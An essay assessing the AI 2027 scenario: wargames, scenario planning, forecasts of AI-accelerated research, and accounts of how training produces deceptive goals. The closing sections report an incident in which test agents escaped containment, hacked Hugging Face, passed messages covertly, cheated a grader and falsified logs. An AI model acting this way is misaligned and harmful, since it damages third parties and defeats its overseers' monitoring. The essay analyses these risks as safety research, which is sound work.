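A lone author decides what every character does and can easily make them all do what the plot needs. A tabletop exercise gives those decisions to different people. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can supply some of those things. Avin (2024) similarly argues that individual experts tend to predict badly because they have biases and incomplete views, and miss how one change feeds back into another.

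The *AI 2027* team used such games to prepare the scenario and has now run its standard one more than 30 times. It takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. Play starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this date because it thinks the story is fairly robust until then, but that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards.

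No two games go the same way. Most end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. In some, the governments do too little and lose power to the leading company. AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. The number of games that reach superintelligence is weak evidence about the real world, since the players begin with an AI that has already automated most of the programming. The variety of outcomes is more informative because it suggests that much still depends on what people decide after that point.

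RAND, an American research organisation, runs a shorter game that takes two hours and requires no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people play senior officials advising the US president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Experts brief the players on a crisis, and the players discuss what to do. The crisis then changes, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the arguments.

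*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such scenario, with 50 players in all. It begins with a huge cyberattack on American robots, vehicles, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

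In all four games the players argued about who had launched the attack, because the best response to one attacker ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter it from moving on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A writer knows who the attacker is and can easily forget how little the characters know. The players didn't know, so they found a way for a rogue AI to benefit from confusion it didn't have to plan.

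The players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it, since private companies own most of them. Many thought that a rogue AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop. This opinion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organisers had written the wide spread into the scenario. The games could test how people would respond to such an AI, but not whether one could spread that far. In addition, most of the 50 players were researchers, and 17 were current or former officials.

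In a later report from the same series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten games with 119 players. In the games, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

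By October 2025 the RAND team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. More games can show which arguments keep coming up, but they can't show how likely an outcome is, because the organisers still choose the crisis. In games where players' moves have consequences, someone also has to decide on the spot whether each move works.

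### Several futures at once

The older tradition of scenario planning also goes back to RAND. Herman Kahn, a strategist there in the 1950s, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack adapted the method for the oil company Shell. He gave managers several futures to compare, including one in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices, as they did in late 1973.

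Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, floods will reach the cities downstream within days. A good set of scenarios includes what is bound to happen in every story and varies only what is uncertain. Planners in this tradition usually don't assign probabilities, partly because managers who hear that one future is the most likely tend to prepare for it and neglect the rest.

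The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 follow this approach. For the original set, made in 2023, the Government Office for Science picked five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Staff removed the combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

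The updated set, published in June 2026, treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again has five stories. AI progress slows in *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, though AI still does a lot of damage in the latter. It continues at about its current pace in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, but people keep an active part in most work only in the former. In *Take-Off*, the closest to *AI 2027*, progress accelerates, developers neglect safety as they race each other, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The stories include no new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and see what changes. The office did not estimate how likely each story is.

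The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a similar method for its five scenarios, each with two endings. It started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, then commented on the drafts. Some of the feedback changed the plots. CFG had expected an arms race between America and China to end in open conflict, but reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, so the arms-race scenario now has both endings.

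CFG outlined its stories first and then chose growth rates to suit them, whereas the early periods of *AI 2027* start from a trend. The computing power used in CFG's largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in the scenario where progress stalls and 3.5 times a year in the one where it takes off. These rates help a reader compare the stories, but they are not grounds for treating the faster one as a forecast.

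CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future on its own terms. Readers can't infer probabilities from its choice of stories either. The team left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, even though it didn't think them unlikely. It wanted to keep the set small and thought officials had more to learn from futures that go wrong.

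## Could AI go from research assistant to superintelligence in two years?

The timetable of *AI 2027* depends mainly on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. The multiplier accounts for all the time research takes, including waiting for experiments to finish. If a researcher spends two days of a five-day week writing code and three waiting for results, an AI that wrote the code instantly would cut the week's work to three days, a multiplier of only about 1.7.

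### The multiplier in the story

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Who does the research at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | People, with Agent-1 as an assistant |
| January 2027 | 3 | People who each manage a team of Agent-2 copies |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 writes all the code, and people decide what to try |
| June 2027 | 10 | Mostly Agent-3, though research would slow by half without the people |
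| August 2027 | 25 | An improved Agent-3 |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4, with people barely able to follow |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which OpenBrain's AIs can't speed up because data centres take time to build. If an ordinary year's progress counts as 1, a multiplier of 10 raises algorithms' contribution from 0.5 to 5, while computing power still contributes 0.5. Overall progress is then 5.5 times as fast, which the scenario rounds to about 5. By the same calculation, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 50 makes it 25.5 times as fast.

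A shortage of chips keeps the September figure lower than the number of researchers would suggest. OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better researcher than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. But testing an idea for training a better AI takes chips, and OpenBrain has far more researchers than it had a year earlier and only somewhat more chips. Most of the new researchers' ideas therefore have to wait to be tested.

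Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a rule of thumb for the size of this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a 50-fold speedup takes 2,500 times as much labour. Agent-4's thinking speed provides a factor of 50, so its 300,000 copies and their talent have to provide only another factor of 50 between them. Cotra points out that extra workers add much less than extra speed, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

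### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* splits the last stretch into four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every mental task in AI research, including choosing what to study | August 2027 |
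| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The team estimated how long each gap would take by dividing the time people would need without AI by the speed-up from AI. A gap that would take them ten years would take six months with a constant speed-up of 20.

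Running this calculation backwards shows what the dates imply. The multiplier climbs from 4 to 25 between March and August. If it climbs smoothly between the published figures, those five months contain a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The three months from August to November contain at least eleven years. So the story assumes that human researchers working alone could turn an automated coder into an AI that beats them at all of AI research in about four years, and could make that AI vastly better in another decade or so.

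Nobody has crossed either gap, so both figures are educated guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the human-only estimate for the first gap were three times as long and the speed-up a third as large, the five months would become 45. The scenario's own margin of error, up to five times slower or faster, is about right for this kind of calculation.

### The dispute over the first milestone

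Every later date depends on when the superhuman coder arrives, which the team estimated partly from time horizons. METR's measurements at the time showed the horizon doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The team thought that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. The team then added time for differences between METR's test tasks and real work at an AI company.

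In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of the computer model behind this forecast. One of its main targets was a version of the trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The endless series of doublings adds up to 40 months, after which the time horizon is infinite.

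Under this assumption, today's AI capabilities hardly affect the forecast. If each doubling takes less time than the last, an AI that can now do one-hour tasks reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 27 months. An AI that can now do only one-minute tasks gets there just six months later. With steady four-month doublings, they would take 44 and 68 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't settle.

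titotal also noticed that the curve in a widely shared graph had not come out of the model at all. The team accepted this. A note added to *AI 2027* in December 2025 says that a mistake had gone into generating the original curve and replaces it with one the model did produce. Changes to the model in July 2025 had already pushed its median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half.

The authors kept the idea that doublings get faster. They argue that a person needs many new skills to go from minute-long tasks to hour-long ones, but few to go from a one-month project to a two-month one. An AI with every skill a person has could keep going indefinitely, so the curve has to bend upwards somewhere. That seems right to me, but it gives no reason to choose 10% in particular.

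The team also answered that it had never based its forecasts on the model alone. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he had allowed for factors the model left out. The team now prefers to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

The critique weakens the case for the date of the first milestone much more than the case for the passage from there to superintelligence. A superhuman coder that arrived in 2030 could still set off the same nine months of events. That depends on what happens once AI does the research.

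### When does progress feed on itself?

Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. For progress to speed up despite this, each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double software quality, measured by how much useful research the same chips can do.

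The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In the fast case, each doubling of research yields two doublings of quality, and in the slow case it yields half a doubling. The first stage takes a year in both cases. For simplicity, the researchers switch to the new software only at the end of a stage. Research is measured in years of work at the starting speed.

| Stage | Research needed | Fast case: speed | Fast case: time | Slow case: speed | Slow case: time |
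|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 months | 1.4 | 17 months |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 3 months | 2 | 24 months |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 1.5 months | 2.8 | 34 months |

In the fast case, the software is 256 times as good after less than two years, and the next stage takes about three weeks. In the slow case, it is four times as good after more than seven years, and each stage takes longer than the last. If each doubling of research yielded exactly one doubling of quality, every stage would take 12 months. Any real explosion would end when software reached some limit, but the fast case shows how a great deal of progress could fit into two years, as the scenarios require.

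A limited supply of chips can change this result. If experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's rule of thumb, software that is four times as good makes research only twice as fast. In the fast case, each stage then needs twice as much work than the one before but proceeds twice as fast, so every stage takes 12 months and there is no explosion. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore expect very different futures because they disagree about how much an AI researcher can do without more chips.

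In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, expects that automating the research would make AI progress two to three times faster, even if it fell short of the threshold and never accelerated after that. He doubts that the world could cope with even this speedup.

### Time horizons and pretraining loss

By late 2026 there was much more evidence than when the scenario came out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

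At that pace, AI would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours after a little over six more doublings, in the autumn of 2028. That is a year and a half after the superhuman coder appears in the story, and the AI would complete tasks of that length half the time, while the team had hoped for 80%. But the companies have better models than the public ones, and nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace the best programmers.

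OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss suggests a sharper change. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it is trained to be a useful assistant, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI released figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, tested on its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Under the usual relationship between loss and computing power, the decline would gradually slow.

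AI that improves AI research would produce a bend like this, but so would other things. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and the company's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied the ideas that had piled up and then used computing power it already had. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, without insisting that it is what happened. If it is right, the steep part of the line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

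Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Broader indices of ability, which do reflect that stage, show no such break in the trend. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

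### Measured speed-ups inside a lab

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive overall, if a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). That is a big assumption, because AI can easily write long-winded code. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

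METR then sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

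The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

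Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they can't check the most important claim, METR's explanation of its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that the redactions include the reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

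A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' work. Cotra's calculation goes like this:

- Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Labour is only one of the things that improve algorithms, the other being experiments. By the square-root rule, labour has to grow by a factor of four to nine.
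- Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, so by now the factor is probably about ten.

Asked informally, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at about twelve. The agreement is striking, but it isn't strong confirmation. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

The result surprised professional forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive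 version of their model. They estimate that progress is five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Part of that forecast comes from the same model, after the team threw out every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if one trusts the model, but the low probability it gave to that estimate is also a reason to trust the model less. The remaining futures are also unusual ones for the model. The team also tried simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in research skill or in how much of its work Anthropic has automated. Most of these point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028, but they all rely on recent data from one company.

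The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the speed-up at all. A comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's report, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough then. The usual explanation was that OpenAI had learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same one-time benefit later.

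METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. A one-time benefit would leave Anthropic's pace at its new level or let it fall back, while AI that keeps getting better at research should raise it further. Another year of data would do much to settle the question, but a year is half the time the scenarios allow.

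### What might hold it back

Some economists have argued that research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows, so speeding up the thinking achieves almost nothing unless the supply of chips for experiments speeds up too. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strong form of this argument, because progress has roughly doubled as labour has accelerated, even though computing power hasn't. The evidence doesn't rule out a chip shortage that slows progress later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, and no amount of intelligence would let a company discover those with a fixed number of chips.

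*AI 2027* replies that better researchers get more out of each chip. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from using computing power more efficiently, so a company that made ten times as much algorithmic progress would move about five times faster overall with no extra chips. This answers the claim that only chips matter, but it doesn't show that a company could achieve the tenfold gain, because researchers made their past discoveries while their supply of chips was growing.

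Diminishing returns are harder to see from outside, because they would show up as a need for ever more effort to keep the same pace. Before AI helped much, companies met that need by hiring more people and buying more chips. Now, as Cotra explains, progress uses up the easier ideas twice as fast while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

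The hardest research skill to automate may be judgement, which people in the field often call taste: knowing which questions to study and which experiments are worth the chips they use. In the story, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best people at building experiments, but its taste would put it in roughly the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's scientists. Taste is hard to train because the results of a choice take a long time to come in and there are few examples to learn from. Once Agent-3 has automated the coding, OpenBrain trains taste by giving teams of Agent-3 copies hundreds of chips and an open research problem, then rewarding them according to how impressive the results are.

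Real models still fall short on research taste. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Trial and error works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer at once, but nobody can check a choice of research direction that way. A company whose AIs had mastered everything except taste would have a superhuman coder but no superhuman researcher, and the story would stop at its first milestone until their taste became superhuman too. That might happen soon, since the recent trend in research taste reaches the superhuman level by the end of 2027 when Lifland and colleagues extend it in a straight line.

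Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded the AI training company Mechanize, expects superintelligence to take longer. He has argued since 2025 that algorithms improved in the past alongside enormous growth in computing power, so their record is weak evidence of how fast they would improve without it. He also expects AI to be slowest to master some things people find easy, such as keeping a messy project on track for weeks. Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't refute his argument about algorithms, because the company's supply of chips was growing throughout.

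Even people who accept METR's findings disagree about how soon AI could take over the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He adds that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change such dates a lot. He warns equally against plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027 and plans that have no fallback if they do.

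## Why would the AI turn against its makers, and why would they not stop it?

Faster research leads to a takeover only if the AI doing it has goals its makers never intended and they keep running it after they have reason to worry. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets these goals from what training rewards. OpenBrain keeps running it because the evidence is weak, the race is close, and the people who are worried have to prove their case.

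### How training changes the goals

The first model in the chain is harmless. It has only learned to predict text, so it can imitate almost any author and has something closer to reflexes than goals. OpenBrain then trains it to write as one particular author, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In the story this works because the model has already learned from text what honesty is, and the training only has to make it settle on that character.

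The trouble starts when OpenBrain trains the model to finish long, difficult jobs. Suppose Agent-3 runs an experiment that fails. A report that makes the failure look like a partial success will score higher than a candid one if the grader can't tell that it's misleading. Over a huge number of jobs, training strengthens whatever in the model produced the higher scores.

*AI 2027* describes how the honest character might wear away under this pressure. The model's idea of honesty can narrow, so that a claim counts as a lie only if the model is sure it is false. Or the model can decide that it is supposed to be helpful as well as honest, and that a lie is acceptable when the job needs one. Its goals change more slowly. Gathering information, acquiring resources and flattering people help with nearly every job, and at first the model does these things to be a better assistant. But working out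 the reason each time takes effort, so training gradually removes that step, and the model comes to want information and influence for their own sake.

This process has not gone far in Agent-2. It flatters people somewhat and repeats OpenBrain's official line, but AI 2027 classes it as mostly aligned. Agent-3 is honest where training can check its answers. It passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning problems, but on politics it repeats the average view of educated people, unless it knows that the user holds a different view, which it then repeats instead. It may also have learned to give its trainers whatever they are looking for. AI 2027 compares it to a teenager who has learned to nod through their parents' lectures, so that more lectures produce more nodding without changing the teenager's opinions.

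Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much heavier training, mostly on long projects for large teams of copies. Copies of Agent-3 help to grade it, though they can no longer follow its reasoning. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and extend their influence, much as companies and ministries do. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

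The step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 is the most speculative part of this account. A model can flatter people for years without plotting against them. Plotting requires goals that last beyond the current job, the knowledge that those goals conflict with the company's, and a reason to think that hiding them will help achieve them. The authors say that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have, and call their account a best guess. It is plausible because it needs no new cause. The same pressure that led Agent-3 to look good also acts on Agent-4, which is clever enough to work out why it should look good and how long it needs to.

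### Wrong goals even with perfect grading

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect an AI to end up with the wrong goals even if the graders never make a mistake. They mainly compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. For most of human history, those tastes led to more descendants. Once people understood chemistry and medicine, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy the tastes without leading to more descendants.

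On this view, many different sets of drives would lead an AI to behave well in training. Its makers can't tell which set it has by grading its behaviour, because all of them earn the same marks. The drives lead to different behaviour only when the AI is clever enough to have options that its training never covered, and by then it may be able to resist correction.

An AI can become dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off. People control the resources and can switch the AI off, and they could also build a rival AI with different goals.

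The two accounts differ on how much it would help to read a model's thoughts. In *AI 2027* the goals go wrong because OpenBrain rewards things it can't check, so better ways of reading those thoughts could put the goals right, as they do in the slowdown ending. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect trouble even then, since developers could see that a goal is wrong without knowing how to install the right one. But evolution is an imperfect guide here, because developers, unlike evolution, can look inside a model, notice a goal that would one day cause trouble and change the training, though so far with crude tools.

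### Why OpenBrain keeps going

The safety team's best evidence is that its methods can miss a hostile model. When it deliberately trains some models to work against people, its usual methods neither remove the hostility nor reliably reveal it. Agent-4 could therefore be plotting and look just as it does now. That is alarming, but it isn't evidence that Agent-4 is plotting, because the team would get the same results if Agent-4 were perfectly loyal.

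The more direct signs, from the noise test and the probes, could each have an innocent explanation, but together they are stronger evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenBrain's leaders initially think there is a 10% chance that Agent-4 is working against them. Suppose also that each sign is four times as likely to come from a disloyal model as from a loyal one, and that neither sign depends on the other. The odds of disloyalty then go from 1:9 to 4:9 after the first sign and to 16:9 after the second, which is a 64% chance.

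A 64% chance is well short of proof that Agent-4 is disloyal, but it also falls far short of showing that Agent-4 is safe. The company carries on if the worried researchers have to prove their case and stops if Agent-4's defenders have to prove theirs. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in the memo and still vote differently because they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

OpenBrain settled this question months earlier, when much less depended on it. In April 2027, while it is still testing Agent-3, most people there think its methods seem to work and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying." When a problem turns up, the researchers patch it. Nobody can tell whether they have fixed the cause or only the symptom, but each patch adds to the record of success. By September, Agent-4's defenders also argue that even a disloyal model could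 do little harm on secure computers with Agent-3 watching it.

Secrecy makes better evidence harder to get. Few people know what the models can do, and OpenBrain has pushed out many of the people inclined to object. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers help find the missing proof. OpenBrain could have invited them much sooner if it had not wanted to keep the project secret.

DeepCent is only two months behind. At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so its lead looks enormous to the committee but also easy to lose. The only proposals for making a pause safe are a last-minute treaty and an attack on Chinese data centres, and both seem extreme. Stopping has an immediate drawback that is easy to describe, while the harm from continuing may never happen. A 6–4 vote to continue is therefore easy to believe. It would be harder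 to believe if OpenBrain were two years ahead, so this part of the story depends on a close race.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of the computers meant to contain them and into other companies' systems. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a difficult test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The company gave the agents weaker safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

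| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out an internal service. The security team starts repairs, which also wipe the messages |
| 8 July | The tests have resumed, and agents set up a new message board |
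| 9–10 July | Agents break into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and find login details for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until it locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–21 July | An alarm goes off at OpenAI, which traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

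OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a short summary under the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

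Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had reached five customer datasets, a database, internal passwords and some stores of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it sent out. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

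### What the agents appeared to want

The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among them. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

Within about four hours, the agents found a way to produce the right flag for any task without doing the work. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents didn't know that OpenAI's version made no such check, and spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, although they could have got full marks before the attack began.

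The agents organised themselves to a degree that surprised the investigators. One agent handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to stop.

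Many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused. One read that others were getting into Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in quickly.

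The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own work. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases they looked at, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic grader. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, though in one of the worst examples an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

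This account is incomplete. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. They couldn't question the model that did most of the damage. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI, which was often unreliable. They didn't study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

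OpenAI's own explanation concerns training and resembles the one in *AI 2027*. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, the model tried increasingly elaborate ways to cheat, and the training rewarded some of them. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI thinks they learned to do this in training that allowed them to work together, then kept doing it on jobs where they weren't allowed to.

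### How people found out, and what OpenAI paused

Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but he criticized its monitoring. He told Fortune that keeping a close eye on what agents are doing is "101 of agent monitoring".

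OpenAI missed a chance to intervene in May, when a team saw the warning signs. The people who handled the outage in July cleared the agents' message board without understanding those signs or what the board was for. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI took away the agents' ability to post messages, but that they found another way. OpenAI already had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

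On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Smaller training runs and product work continued, but its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold. The company also said that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which committed the company to pause development at that level. New safeguards added about 20% to the computing cost of some training. Staff who receive a serious alert must now stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

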